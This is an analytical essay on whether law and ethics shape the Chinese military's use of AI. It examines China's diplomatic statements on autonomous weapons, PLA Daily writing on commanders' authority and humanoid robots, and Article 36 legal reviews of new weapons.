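# Do Ethical and Legal Concerns Shape How China's Military Uses AI? The Evidence

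## What China has promised, and what keeping the promise would look like

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has about two million active members. The Chinese Communist Party commands it through the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Since the late 2010s, China's leaders have told the PLA to build its forces and operations around artificial intelligence, a programme that Chinese military writers call intelligentization. The programme includes drones that fly in swarms, missiles that recognise their targets, and decision support systems, which are software that sorts information, finds targets or proposes plans for a commander.

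China's diplomats tell other governments that AI weapons should stay under human control and be used in line with the law of armed conflict. China publishes little about how the PLA tests, approves and uses these weapons, so outsiders have to judge from indirect evidence whether that position guides practice. The answer also depends on exactly what China has promised, which is less than its general statements suggest.

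### The legal rules and the degrees of control

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that govern how states may fight. Three of its rules come up often in arguments about AI. The rule of distinction allows forces to target combatants and military objects but not civilians. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires commanders to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, and calling off the strike if the target turns out to be something else.

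Software can help with distinction by recognising a tank from its outline. Proportionality is harder to automate, because the value of destroying the tank at a given moment depends on the commander's plan, which a camera can't show. China is a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in detail and requires China to check whether new weapons are legal.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Specialists classify the human role in an attack by how directly a person controls it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With no human in either position, nobody approves the attacks or can stop them. A supervisor who has two seconds to veto a strike, or who sees only a coloured box on a screen,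 counts as on the loop but has little control. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much control is enough, and they still disagree.

### The official position from 2018 to 2026

Most of that argument takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has handled autonomous weapons there, and China has set out its views mainly in papers and speeches to that group and to the convention's conferences.

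In April 2018 the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants such weapons outlawed, then counted China among 26 states in favour of a ban. But the delegation stressed that it meant a ban only on use, not on development or production. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that on the day of the announcement the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements do not contradict each other, since a state can refuse to use a weapon and still hold contests for building it, but they show how little the proposed ban would have restricted the air force. A position paper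 that China had issued a few days earlier was even more guarded. Lawfare pointed out that it did not support a binding agreement and described autonomous weapons very narrowly.

The next paper, in December 2021, dealt with military AI as a whole. Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented it at a review conference of the convention. According to the South China Morning Post, Li asked countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons, and opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority. The appeal to great powers applies to the United States as much as to China.

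China's fullest statement is its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (August 2022). China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control, which China said means that people can suspend it at any time and that its use respects distinction, proportionality and precaution. China also said that states should restrain their research and development, keep people involved throughout a weapon's life, and give those who develop and use it "comprehensive and systematic training".

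Since then, China's wording has varied between documents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), delivered at the United Nations in New York, called for weapons to "remain under human control" and for a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe". The ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) repeated the offer of a treaty once conditions were mature, and asked for agreement beforehand on what counts as such a weapon and on the scope of the rules. It spoke of AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" but left out the phrase about human control.

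Two documents dated 27 November 2025 also differ on human control. In a working paper, China (2025) told the parties to the convention that military AI should comply with the law and that its users should try to minimise collateral casualties. The paper calls for neither human control nor a treaty. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025), a government white paper, describes both human control and ultimate human responsibility as essential. The working paper covers the whole convention, including landmines, in two pages, and the white paper carries more authority, so the omission of human control is weak evidence of a retreat. It does suggest that Chinese drafters do not think every text on military AI must mention human control.

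In September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the convention's next review conference, the Chinese delegate supported new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work". The wording comes from an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), and is not very reliable. The most recent statement came from the PLA, whose air force held a seminar in Zhuhai on 6 December 2026 for officials and representatives from more than 30 countries. An air force official there called for coordination on rules and for exchanges of experience. *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026), a report on the event by the state news agency Xinhua, contains a good deal about cooperation and governance but nothing about human control or the law of armed conflict. The seminar included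 a product showcase and took place on the eve of China's largest air show.

Most of these sentences are advice to everyone, usually worded as "countries should", "all parties should" or "the international community could consider". They don't describe what China's own military does. The white paper comes closer to a promise. In it, the State Council Information Office wrote that China does not and will not join an AI arms race, that it takes steps against proliferation, and that it "strengthens AI-related military ethics and security education". These are claims about China's own conduct, and outsiders can at least look for evidence of the education. None of the documents creates a legal duty. China's legal duties come from treaties it has already joined, and they apply regardless of what its diplomats say about AI.

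China's promise of human control also applies only to weapons, and in 2022 China asked the experts to concentrate on platforms that carry a lethal payload and can kill autonomously. A program that ranks targets for a staff officer carries no payload, so it falls outside that focus. If the officer approves each name in a few seconds, the resulting strikes satisfy the promise even though the software did most of the choosing. The program is still covered by the white paper's broader statement that all military use of AI must comply with the law of armed conflict.

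### Five features, all at once

The scope of the proposed ban depends on how China defines an unacceptable weapon. China listed five features, carried over from the 2018 paper with little change, and suggested a treaty against weapons that have all five. To see how the definition works, suppose a crew launches an armed drone towards a stretch of front. For two hours the drone searches an area the crew has marked on a map, comparing what its camera sees with stored images of air-defence vehicles. When it finds a match, it dives. Nobody approves the attack, but one crew member watches a screen and can press an abort button.

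| Feature | China's definition in short | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive charge or other means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably not: the crew marks the area and can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Once it has started, nobody can stop it | No: the abort button works |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No: it attacks only what matches its stored images |
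| Evolution | It learns by itself and outgrows what people expected of it | No: its software stays fixed |

The drone finds, chooses and destroys a target without anyone's approval, so it is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, with a human on the loop. It certainly has one of the five features, and at most two.

If the enemy jams the radio link, the abort button stops working and the drone flies on without human control. It still attacks only one class of vehicle and still doesn't learn, so it remains outside the ban. But it no longer fits China's description of an acceptable weapon, because people cannot suspend it at any time. The 2022 paper has no category for a weapon that is neither banned nor acceptable. Read strictly, the condition on acceptable weapons is quite demanding, because it excludes any weapon that continues its attack after losing contact. But if "at any time" means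 only "whenever the link works", the condition permits nearly every weapon now on the market.

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, made the main legal criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Mako argued that because the ban covers only weapons with all the listed features, it misses many that could still break the law, including ones that confuse civilians with soldiers or become unpredictable in cluttered surroundings. If the software in the drone described above mistook a bus for a missile launcher, the drone would kill the passengers, but it would not be "indiscriminate" in China's sense because it does not strike regardless of target. Mako reads the Chinese position as, in effect, endorsing weapons with a human on the loop.

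Two of the features also make the ban easy to accept. The law already forbids weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military target, so a treaty against indiscriminate weapons would add little. And hardly any general would want a weapon that develops in ways its makers did not expect and stops responding to its operators, least of all in an army built on obedience to a party. Complying with such a ban is therefore almost no evidence of scruples.

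At the same Geneva talks, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden suggested a different ban, on lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. That is also a narrow class, and the drone with a working abort button would fall outside it too. But the European test concerns only control, so a weapon would not also have to be indiscriminate and self-improving to be banned.

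Chinese officials do not accept that their definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes research in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics* based on interviews with Chinese delegates. The delegates expected weapons with no human oversight to arrive soon, above all in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. On that view, the definition anticipates a real danger. This explains well enough why the definition includes autonomy, but not why a weapon with no human oversight should escape prohibition merely because it picks its targets from a fixed list.

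China left the list of five features open by introducing it with the words "include but not limited to", and asked for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution. The paper leaves weapons with only four of the features to regulation and existing law, and does not state that all of them are lawful. But each country would decide on its own regulatory measures to suit its situation. China proposed the protocol on blinding lasers as the model for the ban. That protocol prohibits the use and transfer of those weapons but not their development, which fits what the Chinese delegation had said in 2018.

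### What China did when asked to commit itself

When Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment, with no treaty behind it and no means of inspection. It covers only the final decision, so it leaves open what part AI may play in early warning or in advising leaders.

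The pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control also required nothing new of the Chinese system. In its 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office described nuclear command as "highly centralized", with units acting in the strictest compliance with the orders of the Central Military Commission. Leaders who hold launch authority that tightly would keep it from a machine whether or not they cared about the law of armed conflict. The pledge may well be sincere, but it is poor evidence that legal or ethical concern produced the restraint.

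China has been more cautious on conventional weapons. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Mako reports that 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Days earlier, the Chinese delegation had told the same committee that it supported negotiating a binding treaty when conditions were mature. The abstention is consistent with that statement, because China alone judges when conditions are mature. It also set China apart from the United States and Russia without limiting China's freedom of action.

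One of China's stated conditions then came closer to being met. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The chair of the preparatory meeting that followed told delegates that the group had agreed on a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). On 29 October the First Committee voted again, on a resolution calling for the convention's members to advance to negotiations. It passed with 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China therefore did not vote against the resolution, but these figures do not show whether it voted in favour.

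The highest-stakes test was the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, which ran into the early hours of the 21st. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed that states negotiate a protocol and finish the draft by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Later the words "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared, and "elaborate" replaced "negotiate". The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

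Løvold attributes the dilution to Russia and the United States and does not mention China. Since the decision needed consensus, China must have gone along with it. The result suits China's long-held position because it keeps the talks in Geneva, preserves every party's veto, and postpones the question of binding force. Because Russia refused the word "negotiate", China did not have to show whether it would have accepted it. The episode therefore does not show whether China would follow through on its offer of a treaty, which still has no date or agreed definition.

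### The traces that law and ethics should leave

Diplomatic statements can be sincere and still never reach a military unit. To reach one, they have to be turned into regulations, manuals and orders that tell officers what to do and set out consequences for ignoring them. Even these don't establish how an army behaves, because armies break their own rules and do many things that no rule prescribes. Motives are the hardest to establish. If a PLA drone has an abort button, that is consistent with what China's diplomats have said, but it doesn't show that anyone fitted the button because of those statements or because of the law.

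In the white paper, the State Council Information Office wrote that people must control weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions", and put compliance with the law of armed conflict in a separate sentence. Preventing unauthorised action is a matter of discipline. A weapon that fires only when ordered would fully meet that requirement, even if it killed every civilian in the area it was ordered to fire on.

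China has nevertheless said enough to predict what we would see if it kept its promises. If PLA weapons meet the 2022 description of acceptable systems, their designs should let people suspend an attack and include a safe response if the communication link fails. If people stay involved throughout a weapon's life, tenders, the public notices in which the PLA asks suppliers for bids, should specify what the operator sees, decides and can undo. The promised training should appear in military academies, exercises and the military press, where the newspaper PLA Daily already publishes instructions for commanders on their role alongside intelligent machines. Legal checks on new weapons should involve someone with the power to send a design back for changes.

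Many of these traces would appear in any competent army, because commanders want weapons that work and that they can control. The traces are evidence about the role of law or ethics only when they come from measures that sacrifice some military advantage or serve only to protect people whom the law protects.

| Where to look | What any careful army would want | What points towards law or ethics |
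|---|---|---|
| Weapons legal reviews | Tests of accuracy, range and failure rates | A lawyer's finding that restricts, changes or delays a weapon |
| Training | Operators practise taking over when the software fails | Operators practise refusing a useful strike because of civilians nearby, with a legal adviser in the exercise |
| Tenders and contracts | An abort command, a secure link, a ceiling on false alarms | Lists of protected sites, estimates of civilian harm, records that an investigator could use afterwards |
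| Weapon design | Recognition of friendly forces; return to base when the link fails | The weapon holds fire when it cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, even if a target gets away |

The middle column helps show whether humans keep control, and the right-hand column helps show why. The division is imperfect. A government might order estimates of civilian harm because it fears bad publicity or wants to govern the population afterwards. Still, a request for such an estimate in a tender is much stronger evidence of legal influence than a request for an abort command.

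Missing evidence also needs careful interpretation. States seldom publish their weapons reviews, and Mako notes that China resembles other major powers in this, so the lack of a published Chinese review is weak evidence that no reviews happen. An omission is more informative in documents where the PLA otherwise gives plenty of detail. If a tender specifies the camera's resolution, the processor and the permitted error rate but never mentions civilians, either the buyers did not think of civilians as a design problem or they dealt with them in a document that suppliers receive privately. One such tender is not conclusive, but the same omission across hundreds would be hard to attribute to chance.

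The clearest evidence against the promise would be a tender or design that requires a weapon to keep selecting and attacking new targets after its operators have lost the means to stop it. That would contradict the wording "can be suspended by human beings at any time", unless the phrase is read so loosely that it rules out nothing.

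## What the PLA's own writing shows

Chinese officers and military scholars write about AI mainly for each other, in Chinese, and they produce far more text than China's diplomats do. The most prominent outlet is PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which ran about 2,500 articles touching on AI in 2025. If China's statements about human control were meant only for the talks in Geneva, one would expect these writers to ignore or contradict them. Several researchers have studied these texts, some by counting phrases across tens of thousands of articles and others by reading a few dozen documents closely.

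### Counting articles on the commander's authority

The largest count is in Lim (2026), *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and picked out roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim then searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or the responsibility for it, in wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

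| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Link AI to command | no figure given | no figure given | roughly 3-fold |
| Affirm the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Affirming articles as a share of all AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

The affirmations went from less than one a week to about three a week. PLA Daily was also writing far more about AI, but that explains only part of the rise. If the share of AI articles containing an affirmation had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 in 2025, rather than the actual 153.

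The articles that link AI to command make a narrower and better baseline, because an article about the batteries in a rescue drone has no reason to discuss who commands. Lim reports that these articles roughly tripled. Tripling 45 gives 135, only 18 short of the actual figure, and since the tripling is approximate, even that gap may not be real. The safest reading is that writers who discussed AI and command affirmed the commander's authority about as often in 2025 as in 2018, or slightly more often. Even a steady rate is informative, because the PLA had reasons to let the theme fade. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), describes AI as essential to the PLA's long-term goals, the most ambitious of which is to match or exceed the American military by mid-century.

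Keyword counts cannot support more precision than this. A search may pick up articles that only describe American doctrine, and it will miss articles that make the point in unusual words. The count also rises if editors adopt a stock phrase, even when nobody's views have changed. A passing sentence counts as much as a full-page argument. The 2018 starting figure is small enough that misclassifying ten articles that year could move the growth factor from 3.4 to as little as 2.8 or as much as 4.4. Lim presents the numbers as a guide to how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way, not as a close interpretation of each article.

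Lim found almost no support in the articles for letting AI replace the commander. The writers would have AI process information and draft options, while a person makes the decision. On autonomy, they describe a progression from human in the loop to human on the loop to human out of the loop, in which commanders give AI limited freedom of action and keep the power to intervene.

This is authority over an operation, which is looser than approval of each attack. A commander who orders the launch of a drone that then finds its own targets has kept the final decision in the sense these writers mean. The 153 articles are therefore good evidence that the PLA officially opposes putting a machine in command, but much weaker evidence that it officially wants a person to approve every strike.

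PLA writers usually justify the commander's role on grounds of responsibility. A 2025 article argued that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, since only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Critics of autonomous weapons in other countries similarly argue that a machine cannot be held responsible for an unlawful killing. But a PLA commander is also responsible to superiors for the mission's success, which has nothing to do with civilians. Lim found that arguments in operational language, about commanders and battlefields, outnumbered arguments about party control by well over 20 to one. Lim did not publish a count of articles that mention civilians or the law of armed conflict, so the study provides evidence on whether humans keep control but hardly any on whether law is the reason.

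An earlier and much smaller survey touched on ethics directly. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found that the writers expect large advantages from AI but acknowledge ethical dilemmas, along with malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. Alongside these problems, ethics looks like one more risk to manage on the way to fielding the technology.

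### What Chinese writers mean by ethics and control

In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) drew on a wider range of official, military and academic sources. They found that Chinese writers actively debate the ethics of military AI, and identified three principles behind the debate.

One principle in PLA writing is that ethics is not universal and that each sovereign state should work from its own framework. The working paper China submitted in Geneva in 2022 reflects a similar idea by leaving the regulation of acceptable weapons to each country. The principle does not loosen China's treaty duties, but it makes outside judgement harder, because a Chinese writer can call a practice ethical by standards that a foreign critic does not share.

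Another principle is that the party should lead human control. Like the white paper's aim of preventing unauthorised actions, this may have more to do with obedience than with protecting civilians. The two aims would require different actions only if the order itself was unlawful.

The emphasis on the party seems at odds with Lim's finding that party language is rare in these arguments. But the two studies cover different material, and Lim offers a way to reconcile them. Professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the PLA, so an argument made in operational terms can still serve a political purpose. Every PLA commander answers to the party, so someone who defends the authority of "the commander" has little need to mention the party.

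The remaining principle is deliberate ambiguity, which Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson see as a way to balance cooperation abroad against national security. If they are right that the wording is vague on purpose, reading the same documents more closely will not make it clearer.

Ellis (2026), in *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, reached a similar conclusion after coding 31 documents line by line, 15 from the international debate and 16 from the domestic one. Ellis concluded that China intentionally hedges by tailoring its language to the audience, showing commitment to regulation abroad while keeping its freedom to govern autonomous weapons on its own terms at home. Differences between the two sets of documents can't establish that anyone planned them, however, because a foreign ministry and an army newspaper would write differently even without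 coordination.

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, offer an explanation that does not require such a plan. Their school of international relations looks for norms in what people routinely do at work as well as in what they declare. They examined the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. People in each area deal with machine autonomy in their own ways, and these competing practices pull China's position in different directions. The result is an idea of human control with, in their phrase, "many shades of grey".

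Suppose a diplomat, an engineer, a military officer and a manufacturer, one from each of the four areas, meet to discuss the abort button on an attack drone. The diplomat thinks the button makes the weapon acceptable. The engineer sees every press as a sign that the software needs more work. The officer expects the enemy to jam the radio link and does not want a weapon that depends on it. The manufacturer wants to know whether customers will pay for the button. All four could sincerely say that they support human control, but they would design different drones.

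PLA technical papers show how much these outlooks can differ. In the Reuters investigation *From dance floor to war*, Baptista (2026) describes an August 2025 paper by researchers at a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's leading research institution. The researchers modelled an assault on an enemy-held building. Six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, are split between two teams and clear it room by room with ground troops. The researchers expected suitable equipment within five to ten years. They did not specify when the robots may open fire, what weapons they would carry, or how they should deal with civilians.

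The omission could be innocent, since a study of how to compose an assault force might leave the rules for opening fire to others. But soldiers who clear buildings often find families hiding in them, so a team that saw civilians as part of the engineering problem would have had good reason to include them in the model.

Other PLA scholars do discuss the law. In *自主武器如何变革未来战争*, published in a Peking University journal, Zhu and Long (2019) reviewed a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. They presented its central question, whether people should hand life-and-death decisions to machines, and its treatment of the law and ethics of war. They judged the book useful despite what they saw as the limits of Scharre's standpoint. Both reviewers worked at the National University of Defense Technology, whose researchers later modelled the assault without mentioning civilians.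 One would expect this contrast from Qiao-Franco and Bode's account. Because of it, a quotation from one PLA scholar about humanitarian law is weak evidence of what the engineers in another department are doing.

The PLA's research on command is more consistent with what its newspaper publishes. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that scientists at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defence University had built an AI commander and given it supreme authority over virtual forces in large war games. They confined it to the laboratory, and Chen describes AI as forbidden to lead China's real forces. The experiment stays within the limit that PLA Daily's writers set, but it also gives the PLA practical knowledge of what going beyond that limit would involve.

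### The humanoid robot article

In July 2025 PLA Daily published an analysis of humanoid robots as soldiers that discussed law and ethics in unusually plain terms. Dang reports in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters* that the article carried the names of Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang, without specifying their affiliations. Readers therefore could not tell whether the three were lawyers, engineers or staff officers, or whether any of them had a say in how the PLA designs robots.

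The three authors called military humanoids "the most humanlike weapons to date". They warned that large-scale use could lead to indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths, which would inevitably bring legal charges and moral condemnation. They therefore said the military should carry out "ethical and legal research" to "avoid moral pitfalls".

The warning mixes concern about indiscriminate killing, which wrongs the victims, with concern about the charges and condemnation that whoever used the robots would face. An officer who cared only about the PLA's reputation could have written the same sentence. The warning could still matter, since fear of prosecution is one of the ordinary ways law restrains armies.

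The authors also wrote that armed humanoid robots "clearly violate" the first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a rule from science fiction that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Asimov's law is a poor guide for an army, because a robot that followed the law of armed conflict perfectly would still break Asimov's whenever it killed an enemy soldier.

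The article calls for more research, not a halt to development, but one passage may go further. *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops Unleashing Terminator-Style "Indiscriminate Killings"* (2025), a blog repost, quotes a line from it that says designers must build robots to "suspend and limit excessive use of force". A repost is weak evidence of exact wording. If the quotation is accurate, though, it matters more than the rest of the article, because a robot that holds back from excessive force gives up some military advantage for the sake of the people it might kill. An engineer could also turn that requirement into a specification, which isn't possible with a warning about moral pitfalls.

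The newspaper's other writing on humanoids is more enthusiastic. Baptista cites a July 2025 article in PLA Daily which argued that humanoid missions could develop "from supporting combat toward primary combat" and discussed how robots might receive permission to fire on a living target once a human had verified it. Baptista gives no title or authors, so this may be the same article. If it is, the article proposed a way to use armed humanoids and treated human verification as the safeguard that would make this acceptable. Another PLA Daily commentary, summarised in OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’*, discussed the robots' combat advantages and claimed that they could "combine tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence". In August 2026, two days after a robot sports event in China, the newspaper called on researchers to move new technology faster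 from laboratories to training grounds for robotic "combatants".

No order, regulation or design standard for military humanoids has been made public in the 17 months since the July 2025 warning. The PLA could have issued one in secret, but Chinese commentators who returned to the subject in late 2026 still wrote as if the main questions were open. *军用人形机器人走向战场，“终结者”来临？* (2026), an article in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, treated permission for armed humanoids to fire on their own as a matter still under discussion. It warned of a faulty robot killing its own side's troops as well as the enemy's. In *人形机器人上战场*, a commentary in China Youth Daily, Wu (2026) asked whether leaders would start wars more casually if few soldiers died in them, and whether a captured humanoid would count as a prisoner of war or as equipment. Wu mentioned no Chinese rule that answers either question.

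The state-run Science and Technology Daily had a clear motive to cite such a rule when it printed a rebuttal to Baptista's Reuters investigation. In *正听丨别有用心，美造谣中国打造机器人大军*, Zhang (2026) accused Western media of inventing a Chinese robot army, pointed to American humanoids already sent to Ukraine, and stressed that Reuters had found no armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit. Zhang also quoted the UN secretary-general's demand for a ban on killer robots and called on the great powers to agree on rules. A Chinese regulation that kept armed humanoids under human control would have been the best reply available, but Zhang did not mention one. This is only modest evidence that no such rule exists, since a science journalist might not know of an internal military order or be free to publish it.

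The Chinese government is drafting detailed ethical rules for civilian robots. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation on a plan for a compulsory national standard for the ethical design of humanoids. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua report that the PLA's news website also carried, lists some of the intended requirements. A robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask the user to confirm before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. Each unit would also have to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The report mentions household companionship, elderly care, child care and public services, but does not mention weapons.

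The standard is only a proposal, and an industry ministry would not normally write rules for the army. But it shows how a Chinese authority can turn an ethical concern into a requirement that engineers have to meet. As far as the public record shows, no one has even drafted such a requirement to address the concern in PLA Daily about indiscriminate killing.

### What an authorized newspaper can prove

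Nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorization, so its articles are evidence of what the PLA is prepared to endorse, but not of what any officer privately believes, and still less of what a missile battery does when a target appears on the screen. Lim treats the articles on commanders as evidence of "institutional commitment" and not of sincerity. The PLA has approved the same position for more than eight years and declined to revise it, even as the technology changed greatly.

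Approval of a single article shows only that PLA writers may express its view in public. The newspaper printed both a warning about the moral dangers of humanoids and a commentary on their combat advantages. A position carries more weight if many writers repeat it for years and hardly anyone contradicts it. The commander's final authority easily meets that standard, but the call for legal research on humanoids does not, judging by the known articles.

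It is hard to know why an authorized newspaper leaves a subject out. Lim found no article that connects Xi's purges of senior officers with the quality of the data that military AI depends on. This may mean that nobody in the PLA has noticed the problem, or that nobody is allowed to print it. Similarly, if PLA Daily carried no criticism of a Chinese weapon on legal grounds, that would not show whether the PLA's lawyers never object or object only in private.

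These texts are worth counting even though they serve political purposes and PLA editors surely know that foreign analysts read them. The newspaper's main readers are Chinese soldiers, and it also tells them how to do their jobs. Lingua Sinica's *Spare Words Win Wars* describes one such instruction, a prominent front-page report in which the PLA leadership told its people to cut the jargon from their military writing, on the grounds that good writing wins battles. Chinese defence specialists also write openly about their own side's difficulties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, used 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to study the obstacles that Chinese experts see to using military AI. Writers who only wanted to advertise Chinese strength would have left those obstacles out.

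Instruction can also influence officers' conduct in a way that advertising would not. An officer who has read for years that the decision and the responsibility for it belong to the commander knows that "the software recommended it" will be a poor excuse after a failure. That gives the officer a personal reason to check what the software proposes. The effect does not depend on concern for civilians, and it would be strongest where a mistake embarrasses superiors.

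Still, armies tend to repeat instructions that people aren't following, so the steady stream of articles telling commanders to decide for themselves may mean that some of them rely too heavily on AI. The Central Military Commission itself does not assume that units follow orders. Disciplinary regulations it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

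## Legal review of new weapons

Unlike the newspaper articles that the PLA's leaders use to tell officers what they want, a legal review can keep a weapon out of service. Before any unit receives the weapon, a lawyer can invoke the law of armed conflict to demand a design change, limit how troops may use the weapon, or reject it. China took on a duty to conduct these reviews when it joined Additional Protocol I in 1983. They are one of the most direct ways the law could influence Chinese AI weapons.

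### What Article 36 requires

The treaty requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". During the drafting, some governments proposed a special international body, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The final text lets each state judge its own weapons by whatever procedure it chooses.

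The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, suggested in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) that reviewers first look for a treaty or customary rule that bans or restricts the particular weapon, as a treaty does for blinding lasers. If there is none, they turn to the general rules, such as the ban on weapons that troops cannot direct at a specific military target. Reviewers assess whether the weapon's normal or expected use would be lawful, and do not have to foresee every possible misuse.

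The reviewer can also approve a weapon with conditions, which go into the troops' operating procedures. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians well when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much less well at speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give these findings to commanders as a checklist. For AI systems that engineers cannot explain or predict well enough, Buchan suggests stricter conditions: defensive use only, use only in stable surroundings, or direct human control for as long as the system is in the field.

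A Chinese review that imposed the last of these conditions would be unusually valuable evidence, because it would show that a lawyer had required the abort button and why. The button alone shows only that people can stop the weapon.

The duty covers more than weapons in the narrow sense. Buchan counts any equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack as a means of warfare. This includes decision support systems that help officers pick targets, even when an officer makes the final choice. It excludes software that only maps terrain or steers a ship. Attacking with drone swarms would need a review as a method of warfare. Article 36 therefore covers target-ranking programs, which are not among the lethal platforms that China asked the Geneva talks to focus on.

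Lawyers disagree about whether a weapons review should consider ethics. The dispute concerns the Martens clause, an old provision that protects people in cases no treaty covers by appeal to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The ICRC wants reviewers to consider whether a weapon meets those standards. Buchan thinks the clause only helps to interpret other rules and that Article 36 requires no ethical assessment. The Chinese scholars Li Qiang and Xie Dan side with the ICRC. Their article for the ICRC's blog, *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law*, lists the clause among the tests that a new weapon must pass. If PLA reviewers shared this view, their legal reviews would include an ethical assessment.

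### When the review should happen

Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring legal review at four stages: study, development, acquisition and adoption. A light check is enough during study, while a ministry or a university under state contract is still exploring an idea. Development calls for a more thorough review. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another government's findings. The final review takes place before the weapon enters service and can be brief if the earlier reviews were sound.

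Civilian technology moves readily into military programmes in China. On Buchan's reading, if engineers develop surveillance software for the police, the duty to review it begins once the state decides that the software has a military use. Exports can also trigger the duty. Chinese companies need approval from the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission to sell military equipment abroad. On Buchan's account, officials who examine a weapon to decide on an export licence are already studying it, so China would have to review even a drone that the PLA never intends to fly.

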